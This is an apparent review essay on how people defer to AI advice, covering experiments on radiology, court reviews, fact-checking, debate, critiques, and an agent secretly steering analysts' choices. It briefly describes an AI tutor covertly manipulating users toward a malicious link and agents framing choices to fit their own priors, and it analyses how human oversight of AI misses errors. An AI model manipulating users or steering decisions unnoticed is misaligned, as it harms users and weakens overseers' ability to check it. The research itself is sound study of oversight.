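The heart-sound AI was nearly always right at the start, which may have made its later errors harder to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were also correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

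| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI had labelled them wrongly. The drop in accuracy from correctly to wrongly labelled mammograms combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, because neither is compared with unaided readings. The AI's suggestions were all correct at first for every radiologist, so the experiment also can't show how much that start contributed to the drop.

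Reviewers can be justified in becoming somewhat less vigilant after a system starts well. A reviewer who begins with no idea how accurate a system is and sees it get ten cases right should estimate its accuracy at about 92%. If checking takes time, she has good reason to check less. But she may continue to check less after the system gets worse, and so miss the evidence that would lower her estimate.

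The form of the help may affect how quickly this happens. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), an article on government use of AI, describes research in which direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time. When the systems that gave direct answers later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was. One plausible explanation is that people who get only an answer have no result of their own to compare it with, as they would if they had followed instructions and done the task themselves.

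### Higher average accuracy with worse error detection

The largest of these experiments let people choose whether to use AI. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the test's most famous question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

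Participants could consult a chatbot, which hidden instructions made right on some questions and wrong on others. They did so on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If *r* is the share of questions that the chatbot gets right, the average change in accuracy, in points, is

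*25r − 15(1−r) = 40r − 15*

Average accuracy therefore rises whenever the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, people's average accuracy would rise by 23 percentage points, but they would still do 15 points worse than unaided people on the questions it gets wrong. An organisation that tracked only the average would see the large gain but miss this loss. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more reliable chatbot as they treated this one. If they checked its answers less, they would do even worse on the questions it gets wrong.

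Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from delegating a limited task, such as using a calculator to do a sum. They also propose that AI now works as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. But the accuracy figures measure only how much people relied on the AI, not how closely they scrutinized its output first.

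Other results make their interpretation more plausible. People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on fluid intelligence followed the chatbot more, although these are correlations. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors, and confident people have little reason to check again. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. That is compatible with a loss of only 15 points, because many people would have got those questions wrong on their own and some never consulted the chatbot.

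### When errors are rare

Accuracy is an especially poor guide when there are few errors to find. In American debt cases, a court can issue a default judgment against someone who never responds to the lawsuit. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements, and they spend about four minutes on it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases that the court had approved: 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrections before approval.

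They then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the assistant recommends whether to mark it as satisfied and quotes the relevant passages from the case file. In an experiment with 66 law students, those with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time than those without it. The students accepted some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and the gains from right recommendations outweighed the losses from wrong ones.

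The table compares the results for 204 case reviews in each group with the score of an imaginary reviewer who approves everything without reading it. That score is calculated from the number of defects, and the counts of defects caught are calculated from the published detection rates.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy if she approves everything | Students alone | Students with AI | Defects caught alone | Defects caught with AI |
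|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment | 32 | 84% | 78% | 88% | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 91% | 85% | 92% | 13 | 12 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 91% | 90% | 91% | 11 | 17 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 93% | 86% | 95% | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership | 6 | 97% | 88% | 93% | 3 | 3 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 100% | 95% | 98% | none to catch | none to catch |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 100% | 97% | 99% | none to catch | none to catch |

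The reviewer who approves everything is right 94% of the time on average across the seven requirements, as often as the students with AI and more often than the students alone (88%). But she misses all 89 defects, while the students alone caught 67 and the students with AI caught 75.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from students wrongly rejecting fewer requirements. The published rates imply that students working alone wrongly rejected about 145 requirements and missed 22 defects, while students with AI wrongly rejected about 75 and missed 14. Both kinds of error fell, but a tool that only discouraged rejections could have produced much of the same rise in accuracy while letting more defects through. Students had ten minutes per case, and the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which may have affected the unaided group more because it was slower.

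Even without AI, people often misjudge how likely a rare condition is. Suppose 10 of 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have the disease. A test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women will flag 8 of the 10, but also 99 healthy women. About 7% of the women with a positive result therefore have cancer. Many people, including physicians, guess far higher because they give too little weight to how rare the disease is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

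Von Felten and colleagues tested what happens when an AI overpredicts a rare disease. Their 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with one of three diseases, after reading that one of these, dengue fever, is very rare in Europe. They judged 60 cases with a program trained on equal numbers of each disease and 60 with one trained mostly on dengue. Both programs were right on half of the cases shown.

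| | Balanced program | Dengue-heavy program |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice adopted after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

People resisted the dengue-heavy program's advice more than the balanced program's, but they didn't selectively resist the advice that was wrong. They gave up about a quarter of their right answers when the program was wrong, and corrected only 12% of their wrong answers when it was right. Its advice still increased their dengue diagnoses, roughly doubling the odds of choosing dengue over a cold compared with the effect of the balanced program's advice. Over the session, they also began to choose dengue more often before seeing the advice, so the program seems to have changed their sense of how common the disease was.

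Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the program's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. Another possible explanation is that dengue was far more common among the fictitious patients than in the description participants had read. A participant who expected dengue to be rare, as described, would have rejected correct dengue diagnoses, and the study would have counted this as under-reliance.

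### Results pooled across experiments

The result of a single experiment depends heavily on the AI and the task. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a review that combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also fell short of the better of the two on tasks that involved making decisions, and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content than on decision tasks.

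The first ten heart sounds fit this pattern, since the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors using it were less accurate than the AI alone. The later recordings don't, because the doctors were more accurate than the AI but did worse with it than without it. The claim of 96% accuracy may explain the difference, since it gave the doctors a reason to discount their own judgement. The law students are an exception in the other direction. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students using it were more accurate than the assistant alone on six, by margins too small to be statistically reliable. The passages it quoted may have helped, because they let students check a recommendation faster than they could have found the evidence themselves.

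A pooled figure for overall accuracy does not measure how well people catch an AI's errors. Older medical research comes closer. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support systems made a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. They also cite a review in which wrong advice overturned a right answer in 6% to 11% of cases, close to the 7% in their own pathology study. Most of these earlier tasks were simple choices without images, such as whether to prescribe a drug, so the similarity to the pathology result may be partly coincidental.

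### Error rates, session length and stakes

The AI was wrong on half of the heart sounds, half of the fictitious patients and 12 of the 50 mammograms. Researchers use high error rates because they need errors to study. If an AI is right 99% of the time, two-thirds of participants who judge 40 cases will never see it make a mistake. But high error rates exaggerate how much harm bad advice does per hundred cases. They may also make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, so people may catch a smaller share of a reliable system's errors than these experiments suggest.

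Short sessions give people little time to form habits or learn a system's weaknesses. The law students reviewed 12 cases each. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court because reliance may rise or fall with use.

Low stakes are another possible reason for careless review. The pathologists were unpaid and saw no clinical background on the patients, and everyone in the dengue experiment got the accuracy bonus whatever their score. Shaw and Nave tested this by paying people for each right answer and telling them after each question how they had done. People became more accurate, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy. This suggests that low stakes don't fully explain careless review, though small payments are not comparable to having a patient's health or a professional licence at stake.

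Real reviewers may be less careful than participants in experiments. In a random sample of 92 default-judgment requests, the Los Angeles court rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The law students without AI, who had a checklist and more than twice as much time, rejected 8 of the 11 cases with defects that serious. An experiment whose unaided reviewers are this thorough may understate how much an AI could help a busy court.

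## Experiments in which AI helps people check AI

Judging a heart sound or a dating prediction takes a minute, but checking a chatbot's answer can take much longer. One answer may contain thirty claims that each need a separate search, and a developer may want ratings for thousands of answers. A reviewer may also not know enough to find an error in a long proof or program, however much time she has. Researchers therefore give reviewers an AI assistant that looks up sources, lists possible flaws or sets out arguments for each answer. They call this approach scalable or amplified oversight.

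An AI that helps a reviewer check another AI can also be wrong, and the reviewer may defer to either one. If a fact-checking tool marks a chatbot's sentence as accurate and she accepts the sentence for that reason, she is deferring to the tool instead of the chatbot. Accuracy may improve if the tool is good, but a program that copied the tool's verdicts would do equally well. To show that the reviewer adds something, an experiment has to compare her assisted results with those of the checking AI alone, as well as with her own unaided work.

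### Dividing the cases by confidence

In hybridisation, the AI decides the cases on which it is confident, and people decide the rest. This improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on the cases they receive.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested hybridisation at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's chatbot, Gemini. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker, also a version of Gemini, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict as its answer, and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

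People made the decisions on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | All sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| Hybrid | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The hybrid did better than either people or the AI alone. It uses people's judgement where the AI is unsure and defers completely to the AI everywhere else. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to score the result, which probably inflates the score a little. The hybrid also mislabelled about 205 sentences. The AI was confident on roughly 125 of them, so no person decided those.

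The gain from combining human and AI answers nearly disappeared when Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a wider range of questions, from reading comprehension and graduate science to spotting deceptive AI assistants. On 952 test questions, the model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, the majority answer among lay people 49.9% and the best hybrid 69.3%. The hybrid beat the model by about four questions, far too few for the study to detect reliably.

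People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Sending only those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the AI's confidence did not identify them. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. In one set of conversations from these tasks, an AI tutor secretly tried to manipulate its user. People caught attempts to obtain a researcher's email address that the AI missed, and the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. Xu and colleagues suggest dividing such cases between people and the AI by kind of threat, though they base this on a small number of transcripts.

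### What the assistant displays

Jain and colleagues also tested whether their fact-checker could help people with the low-confidence sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were. They compared each of nine displays against no assistance, using a separate group of about 70 raters for each. The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences. The paper gives the unaided raters' score as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in others. The comparisons here use 67.3% because only that figure fits the paper's separate results for sentences the AI got right and sentences it got wrong.

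| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Higher | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning, without a verdict | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict only | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower |
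| Quotations, reasoning and verdict, with or without confidence | Higher | Lower |
| Two opposing outputs | No clear change | No clear change |

Jain and colleagues count a lower score in the last column as over-reliance. Some under-reliance also remained with every display, and it was greatest with opposing outputs and bare search results.

Quotations raised reviewers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 61.5% without quotations and 64.0% with them, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but the overall score implies that accuracy fell to about 45% where it was wrong, nearly cancelling out the gain.

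Raters' sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.85 without help and 1.18 with quotations, but only 0.95 when the AI's reasoning and verdict were added. The verdict mainly made people more willing to agree with the AI, whereas the quotations helped them tell when it was right. This may be because a quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees a statistic with its date can notice that the sentence she is rating refers to a different year, but a verdict of "accurate" gives her nothing to check.

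The evidence for quotations is promising but not strong. Of the nine displays, only quotations had an overall score (73.3%) significantly above the unaided score (*p* = 0.023). If no display had any effect, the chance that at least one of the nine would have a *p*-value that low, with a score either above or below the unaided one, is nearly one in five. Quotations also did not score significantly better overall than most of the displays that included reasoning or a verdict.

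Neither warnings nor bonuses prevented over-reliance. Every display warned raters that the information could mislead them, and the instructions said that the assistant made mistakes. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

Quotations stopped helping as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, and adding quotations made no significant difference. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered the score to 70.0%. The raters had improved while the assistant had stayed the same, so its accuracy was now further below theirs.

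In support of their main claim for combining the two methods, Jain and colleagues report that a hybrid using people with quotations reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for one using unaided people. But the people with quotations worked later, and many could have practised in earlier rounds, which weakens the claim. When the researchers ran both versions at the same time, the hybrids reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them. Practice may therefore explain most of the two-point gain.

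### Two suggested answers

Xu and colleagues tried a different display on the questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. People saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, before answering. On 122 test questions, their accuracy was 38.3%, compared with 28.4% for unaided people and 37.7% for the AI alone. The suggestions helped, but people would have done almost as well by copying the AI's answer every time.

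| | Unaided | With two suggestions | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 (−2.2 to 12.7) |

Accuracy rose slightly where the AI was wrong. Over-reliance should have lowered it, so the figures don't support Xu and colleagues' interpretation of the difference between the rows as over-reliance. Quotations in the fact-checking experiment produced almost the same pattern, which Jain and colleagues call the ideal, with a clear gain where the AI was right and a small, non-significant gain where it was wrong.

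Careful use of the suggestions would also produce a larger gain where the AI is right, because a reviewer can recognise the right answer if it is on the screen, and the suggestions give her much less to work with if it isn't. The gains also may not really differ. The gap between them is 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points by a rough calculation from the two intervals.

The other evidence for over-reliance is that people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But 22% of those people answered correctly, which suggests that the count includes some who chose the model's second suggestion when it was correct. People who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time, but they may have rejected them because they already knew more. Unaided people got 81% of these questions wrong, so most of those who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have answered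 wrongly without it.

Some people may still have been misled, even though the average did not fall. Among the 191 low-confidence questions, Xu and colleagues found 15 on which both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered wrongly, while most unaided people answered correctly. Several were tedious puzzles, on which people may have accepted a suggestion instead of working carefully. But usually only three people answered each question in each condition, with different people in each, so some majorities would have differed by chance. The experiment is consistent with over-reliance on some questions, but it does not show that the suggestions did harm overall.

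### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge can't simply accept what an AI tells her, because the two disagree. Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question herself can still recognise the better case. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. The experimenters choose that answer so that it is right half the time.

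In early experiments, whether debate helped depended on what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 did not help people answer questions about a text. In 2023, debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges when the text was hidden from the judges, but Kenton and colleagues found no consistent advantage over answering directly when it was not hidden.

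More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct a judge's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. They were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, which uses a single adviser. When the consultant argued against what mainstream judges believed, those judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%.

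Carro and colleagues tested judges on little-known scientific and technical subjects, and chose the judges so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Each judge picked one of two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or talked to a consultant, and then picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate, but did not change significantly among those who talked to a consultant (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

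The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because judges who started at 41% would have risen to 50% if the debate had merely confused them into guessing between the two statements. The percentages imply about 90 judges, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and can't be distinguished from guessing. The final score for debate was nine points higher than for consultancy, but that difference has a margin of error of about 15 points.

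The judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. In a larger group that had read debates, 61% of all verdicts were right, but 74% were right when the judge's confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Votes weighted by confidence were 45.8% correct before the debate and 65.3% correct after it. Judges' accuracy did not improve further when they discussed the debate with each other.

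Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate, however, because a reviewer who always accepts the consultant's position scores 50%. In practice, an assistant would normally recommend the answer it rates most likely, so reviewers can do better with debate than with consultancy and still be less accurate than if they had accepted every answer the assistant recommended.

Recchia and colleagues tested people on law, medicine and Lojban questions, where accepting the model's original answers would have given them 75% accuracy. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. These participants moved less towards the model's original answer. On average, they multiplied the odds they gave that answer by 2.9 after the conversation, compared with 5.0 for people who had not read the arguments. They were also right more often when the model was wrong. Their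 final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% without the arguments, but the researchers found no significant benefit overall.

The arguments reduced deference by a similar amount, within the margin of error, whether the model was right or wrong. They seem to have made people more sceptical in general, which helps on questions the model gets wrong but hurts somewhat on the rest. The opposing outputs in Jain and colleagues' experiment helped even less, and raters who saw them scored 64.9%, slightly below the unaided raters. These outputs gave raters about twice as much to read as any other display, and the fact-checker had not been trained to argue for both sides.

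### Written critiques

A critique lists possible flaws in an output, and the reviewer can check them one at a time. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw model-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. That result covers only finding flaws, but reviewers must also recognize good work. If a critic reports flaws that aren't there, a reviewer who believes it will reject good work.

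In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. Critics of this kind that report more real flaws also tend to invent more. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. People did better with CriticGPT than without it, but the results don't show that they added anything to its work.

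People can also judge an AI's critique instead of the original answer. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people reviewed a small language model's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the model's answers. When they reviewed the model's critiques instead, they were right 56% of the time, compared with 48% for the critiques. People did better than the model in both cases, but the model got fewer than half of its answers right, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the result may not extend to stronger models.

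Reviewers who read the same critique may also stop judging independently. In a small trial from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper with the help of one AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who did not have the critique, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, and nobody knows the right rating. But if the critique did make their ratings more similar, an editor who treated them as four independent opinions would be overconfident.

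### When the assistant shares the errors

An assistant is least useful when it misses the errors that the original system makes. This can easily happen because developers often build both from the same model or from similar training data. The reviewer then sees the two systems agree and may take the second as confirmation of the first.

Suppose a chatbot produces 100 answers, ten of them wrong. An AI assistant flags some as suspicious, and a human reviewer rereads only those.

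| | Assistant with different weaknesses | Assistant with the same weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged, of 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Right answers flagged, of 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Answers not flagged | 83 | 89 |
| Chance that an unflagged answer is right | 98% | 91% |

When the second assistant doesn't flag an answer, the reviewer learns almost nothing, because 90% of all the answers were right to begin with. She can't easily notice this, since both assistants flag some answers and some of those flags are correct. If she used to find four of the ten errors by reading everything herself, she now finds two at most and feels more confident about the remaining answers.

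In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people checked long answers from GPT-4 through online research, and half of them also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

Evidence from outside the model can reduce the problem. In the fact-checking experiment, a program verified that the quotations came word for word from web pages, so the model could choose misleading passages but could not invent them. Using different models may also help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss the debates they had read. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance. In panels that mixed several models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels were also told to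 play different kinds of people, so the variety of models may not fully explain the gain.

An assistant can also lead a reviewer to overlook the main question. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5-mini broke each problem into smaller questions, sent people the ones it was unsure about, and combined the results into a final answer. This worked fairly well for problems that depended on a chain of facts. On a set of web-search questions, 55% of the final answers were right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone.

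On the 17 low-confidence deception problems, the same method got none right, while majorities of unaided people got nine right and the AI alone got 14. In one conversation, an AI tutor talked with a user about gardening while secretly trying to get them to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini broke this problem into ten questions about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so answering all ten correctly would not have affected the result.

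## What reviewers say about their own deference

Asking reviewers about their deference is much cheaper than running an experiment. They can say how far they trust a system, how often they check its output and whether a decision was really theirs. But a reviewer doesn't know what she would have decided without the AI, so she can only estimate how much it influenced her.

People can miss a steady disadvantage when they can't see how they would have done otherwise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a market in which AI agents haggled over second-hand goods for 69 of its employees. In some runs, each employee had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, and none saw the deals the other model would have made. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that the stronger model sold the same items for $2.68 more on average, but people with the weaker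 one didn't notice that they were losing out.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin toss

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, of Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured an AI's influence directly and then asked people about it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the trial in detail. The participants were 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out whether one thing causes another. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent. They assessed whether a fictional advisory programme had made farms more productive, and recommended whether to expand it or end it.

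During their work, the analysts made four choices, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data, and to give it up if the evidence went against it.

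The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% used at least one argument that the agent had made, sometimes in almost the same words, and 15% mentioned that it came from the AI. In the closing questionnaire, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as those who said it had played the leading role. With groups of about 25 people, though, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

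The 52% and the 86% are consistent, because the question was about the recommendation and not the four choices that led to it. The agent had less influence on the recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured something else. By then, the analysts had their numerical results and a threshold for success, a productivity gain of 3% to 4%. An analyst could use the agent's measure of productivity, compare the result with the threshold herself and truthfully call the recommendation mostly hers, even though the agent's advice had affected the result.

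The evidence for any effect on the recommendation is also weak. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives *p*-values of 0.037 before adjusting for the analysts' characteristics and 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusts for them. Both tests were one-sided, and two-sided tests would roughly double the values.

### When neither option is wrong

Over-reliance and under-reliance are undefined when both options are defensible. For example, an analyst who measures yield per hectare because the agent argued for it hasn't accepted a wrong output. The 86% therefore isn't a rate of over-reliance, and it doesn't show that the agent made the work worse.

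Three of the 50 people who worked with the agent made serious errors of method that the researchers could identify, compared with six of the 11 who worked without it. Those with the agent also finished faster, in a median of 65 minutes compared with 90. But the 11 had chosen to work without the agent and were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain either difference.

The coin toss measures influence instead of error. Without any influence, analysts would match the agent's option about half the time, even if one option were much more popular. Suppose 70% of analysts prefer yield per hectare. They match the agent 70% of the time when the coin favours that measure and 30% of the time when it favours the other, which averages 50%. If the coin favours each option equally often, its effect in percentage points is

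*effect of the lean = 2 × (percentage who follow it) − 100*

This is the share of people who choose an option when the agent favours it, minus the share who choose it when the agent favours the other option. The table's second column comes from Obozrevatel, and the formula gives the third.

| Choice | Followed the agent's lean | Effect of the lean, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% | 84 |
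| Weighting of the data | 90% | 80 |
| Method of comparison | 82% | 64 |
| Which farms to include | 81% | 62 |
| Average | 86% | 72 |

On average, then, about 72 of every 100 choices would have gone the other way if the coin had.

This much influence matters even when neither option is wrong, because the choice of method can change the result. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), a Stanford study, compared AI agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same immigration data. The agents reproduced most of the gap between the estimates of teams with different ideologies. In 78% of cases, most of the human experts who reviewed a report found it acceptable, although the reports reached opposing conclusions. A second reviewer who reads only the final report may therefore find no fault with it, whichever way the agent leaned.

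The same paper proposes a measure called the m-value, the probability that a reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Readers can tell from a low m-value that most reasonable analyses would have given a weaker result, without anyone having to remember who made which choice.

Shared influence can also make agreement between teams misleading. Suppose ten teams choose between two equally good measures. If each team chooses independently and at random, nine or more will pick the same one about 2% of the time. If all ten use an agent that favors the same measure, and follow it 86% of the time, nine or more will agree 58% of the time. A reader who believed the teams had worked independently would take their agreement as strong evidence for the measure.

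The figure may be lower than 86% in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' leans and tested only one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The participants had also chosen to use an agent. When Anthropic surveyed social scientists in early 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and those who do may be more willing than others to take an agent's advice.

However, agents do have biases that nobody assigned them. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that framed open analytical choices to fit their prior beliefs, even under neutral instructions, and suggests that clearer instructions about the right analysis may reduce this. Caldwell, in *Three Tips We Learnt from Benchmarking Claude as a Quant Analyst*, found that agents sometimes chose a statistical method because of the programming language or available software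 rather than the research question.

Even when a question has no single right answer, researchers can score answers as better or worse, so following poor advice can still count as over-reliance. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored the quality of treatment decisions for patients with sepsis. The study withheld the AI's advice on one randomly chosen case per clinician, to see how clinicians decided without it, and analysed good and poor advice separately.

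### Persuasion, indifference or unnoticed deference

The analysts may have been persuaded by a good argument. TecnoAndroid points out that following convincing and methodologically sound reasoning doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. On this reading, the analysts relied on the agent without deferring to it, like the hotel-review participant who rereads the review and finds a phrase that changes her mind.

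But other analysts heard the opposite case and mostly accepted it. An analyst who knows that both options are defensible should expect a good case for either and discount a one-sided argument. The size of the coin's effect suggests that many analysts did not do this. Honest persuasion may therefore explain their choices, but it would not show that they weighed both options.

They may also not have cared much which option they used. For someone without a preference, accepting the agent's suggestion saves time and seems to have no downside. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that people's answers to the same questions change even over short periods. An analyst's first thoughts about a fictional farm programme may be no more stable than those answers.

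Some of the analysts had stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Random changes of mind would have been about equally common in both situations, so they can't explain the gap. (The agent's agreement probably kept some analysts from switching, so 6% may understate how often they would have changed their minds unprompted.) Weakly held preferences could still explain why so many switched.

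These figures also suggest that analysts who had not stated a preference followed the agent even more often. If the coin agreed with half of the stated preferences, analysts who had stated one ended up with the agent's option in about 77% of cases, the average of 94% and 60%. The rest must have followed it more than 86% of the time to produce the overall average. This fits the researchers' explanation that experts often form their opinions during the work rather than beforehand.

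The Algorithmic Bridge's *New Study*, a commentary on the trial, goes further, claiming that people who switch then convince themselves that the decision was theirs. The borrowed arguments seem to support this, but the number of reasons to prefer yield per hectare is limited, and some analysts would have thought of them unaided, although that explains nearly identical wording less well.

The analysts who didn't mention the agent may still have known where their arguments came from. People justifying a method normally give their reasons without explaining how they thought of them. People may also want to hide their use of AI. In Anthropic's interviews with 1,250 professionals, 69% of those from the general workforce mentioned a social stigma around it, according to The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds*. One fact checker reported telling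 nobody about the process.

Further experiments could separate these explanations. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* offers a useful design, with one adviser that matches a participant's preferred decision, another that matches only her reasons, and a third that matches both. In the farm task, researchers could have some agents state a preference without arguing for it. If analysts followed those agents just as often, persuasion could not be the main explanation. Researchers could also ask analysts which of their choices the agent had changed, and compare the answers with the effect of the coin. For now, deference that people fail to notice is only one plausible reading of the trial.

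### How often people say they check

Surveys differ widely on how much people check AI output. In the most reassuring one, Omni Calculator, a maker of online calculators, surveyed over 400 American engineers and engineering students. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports that only 6% trusted AI results without hesitation and nearly nine in ten said they verified the results before relying on them.

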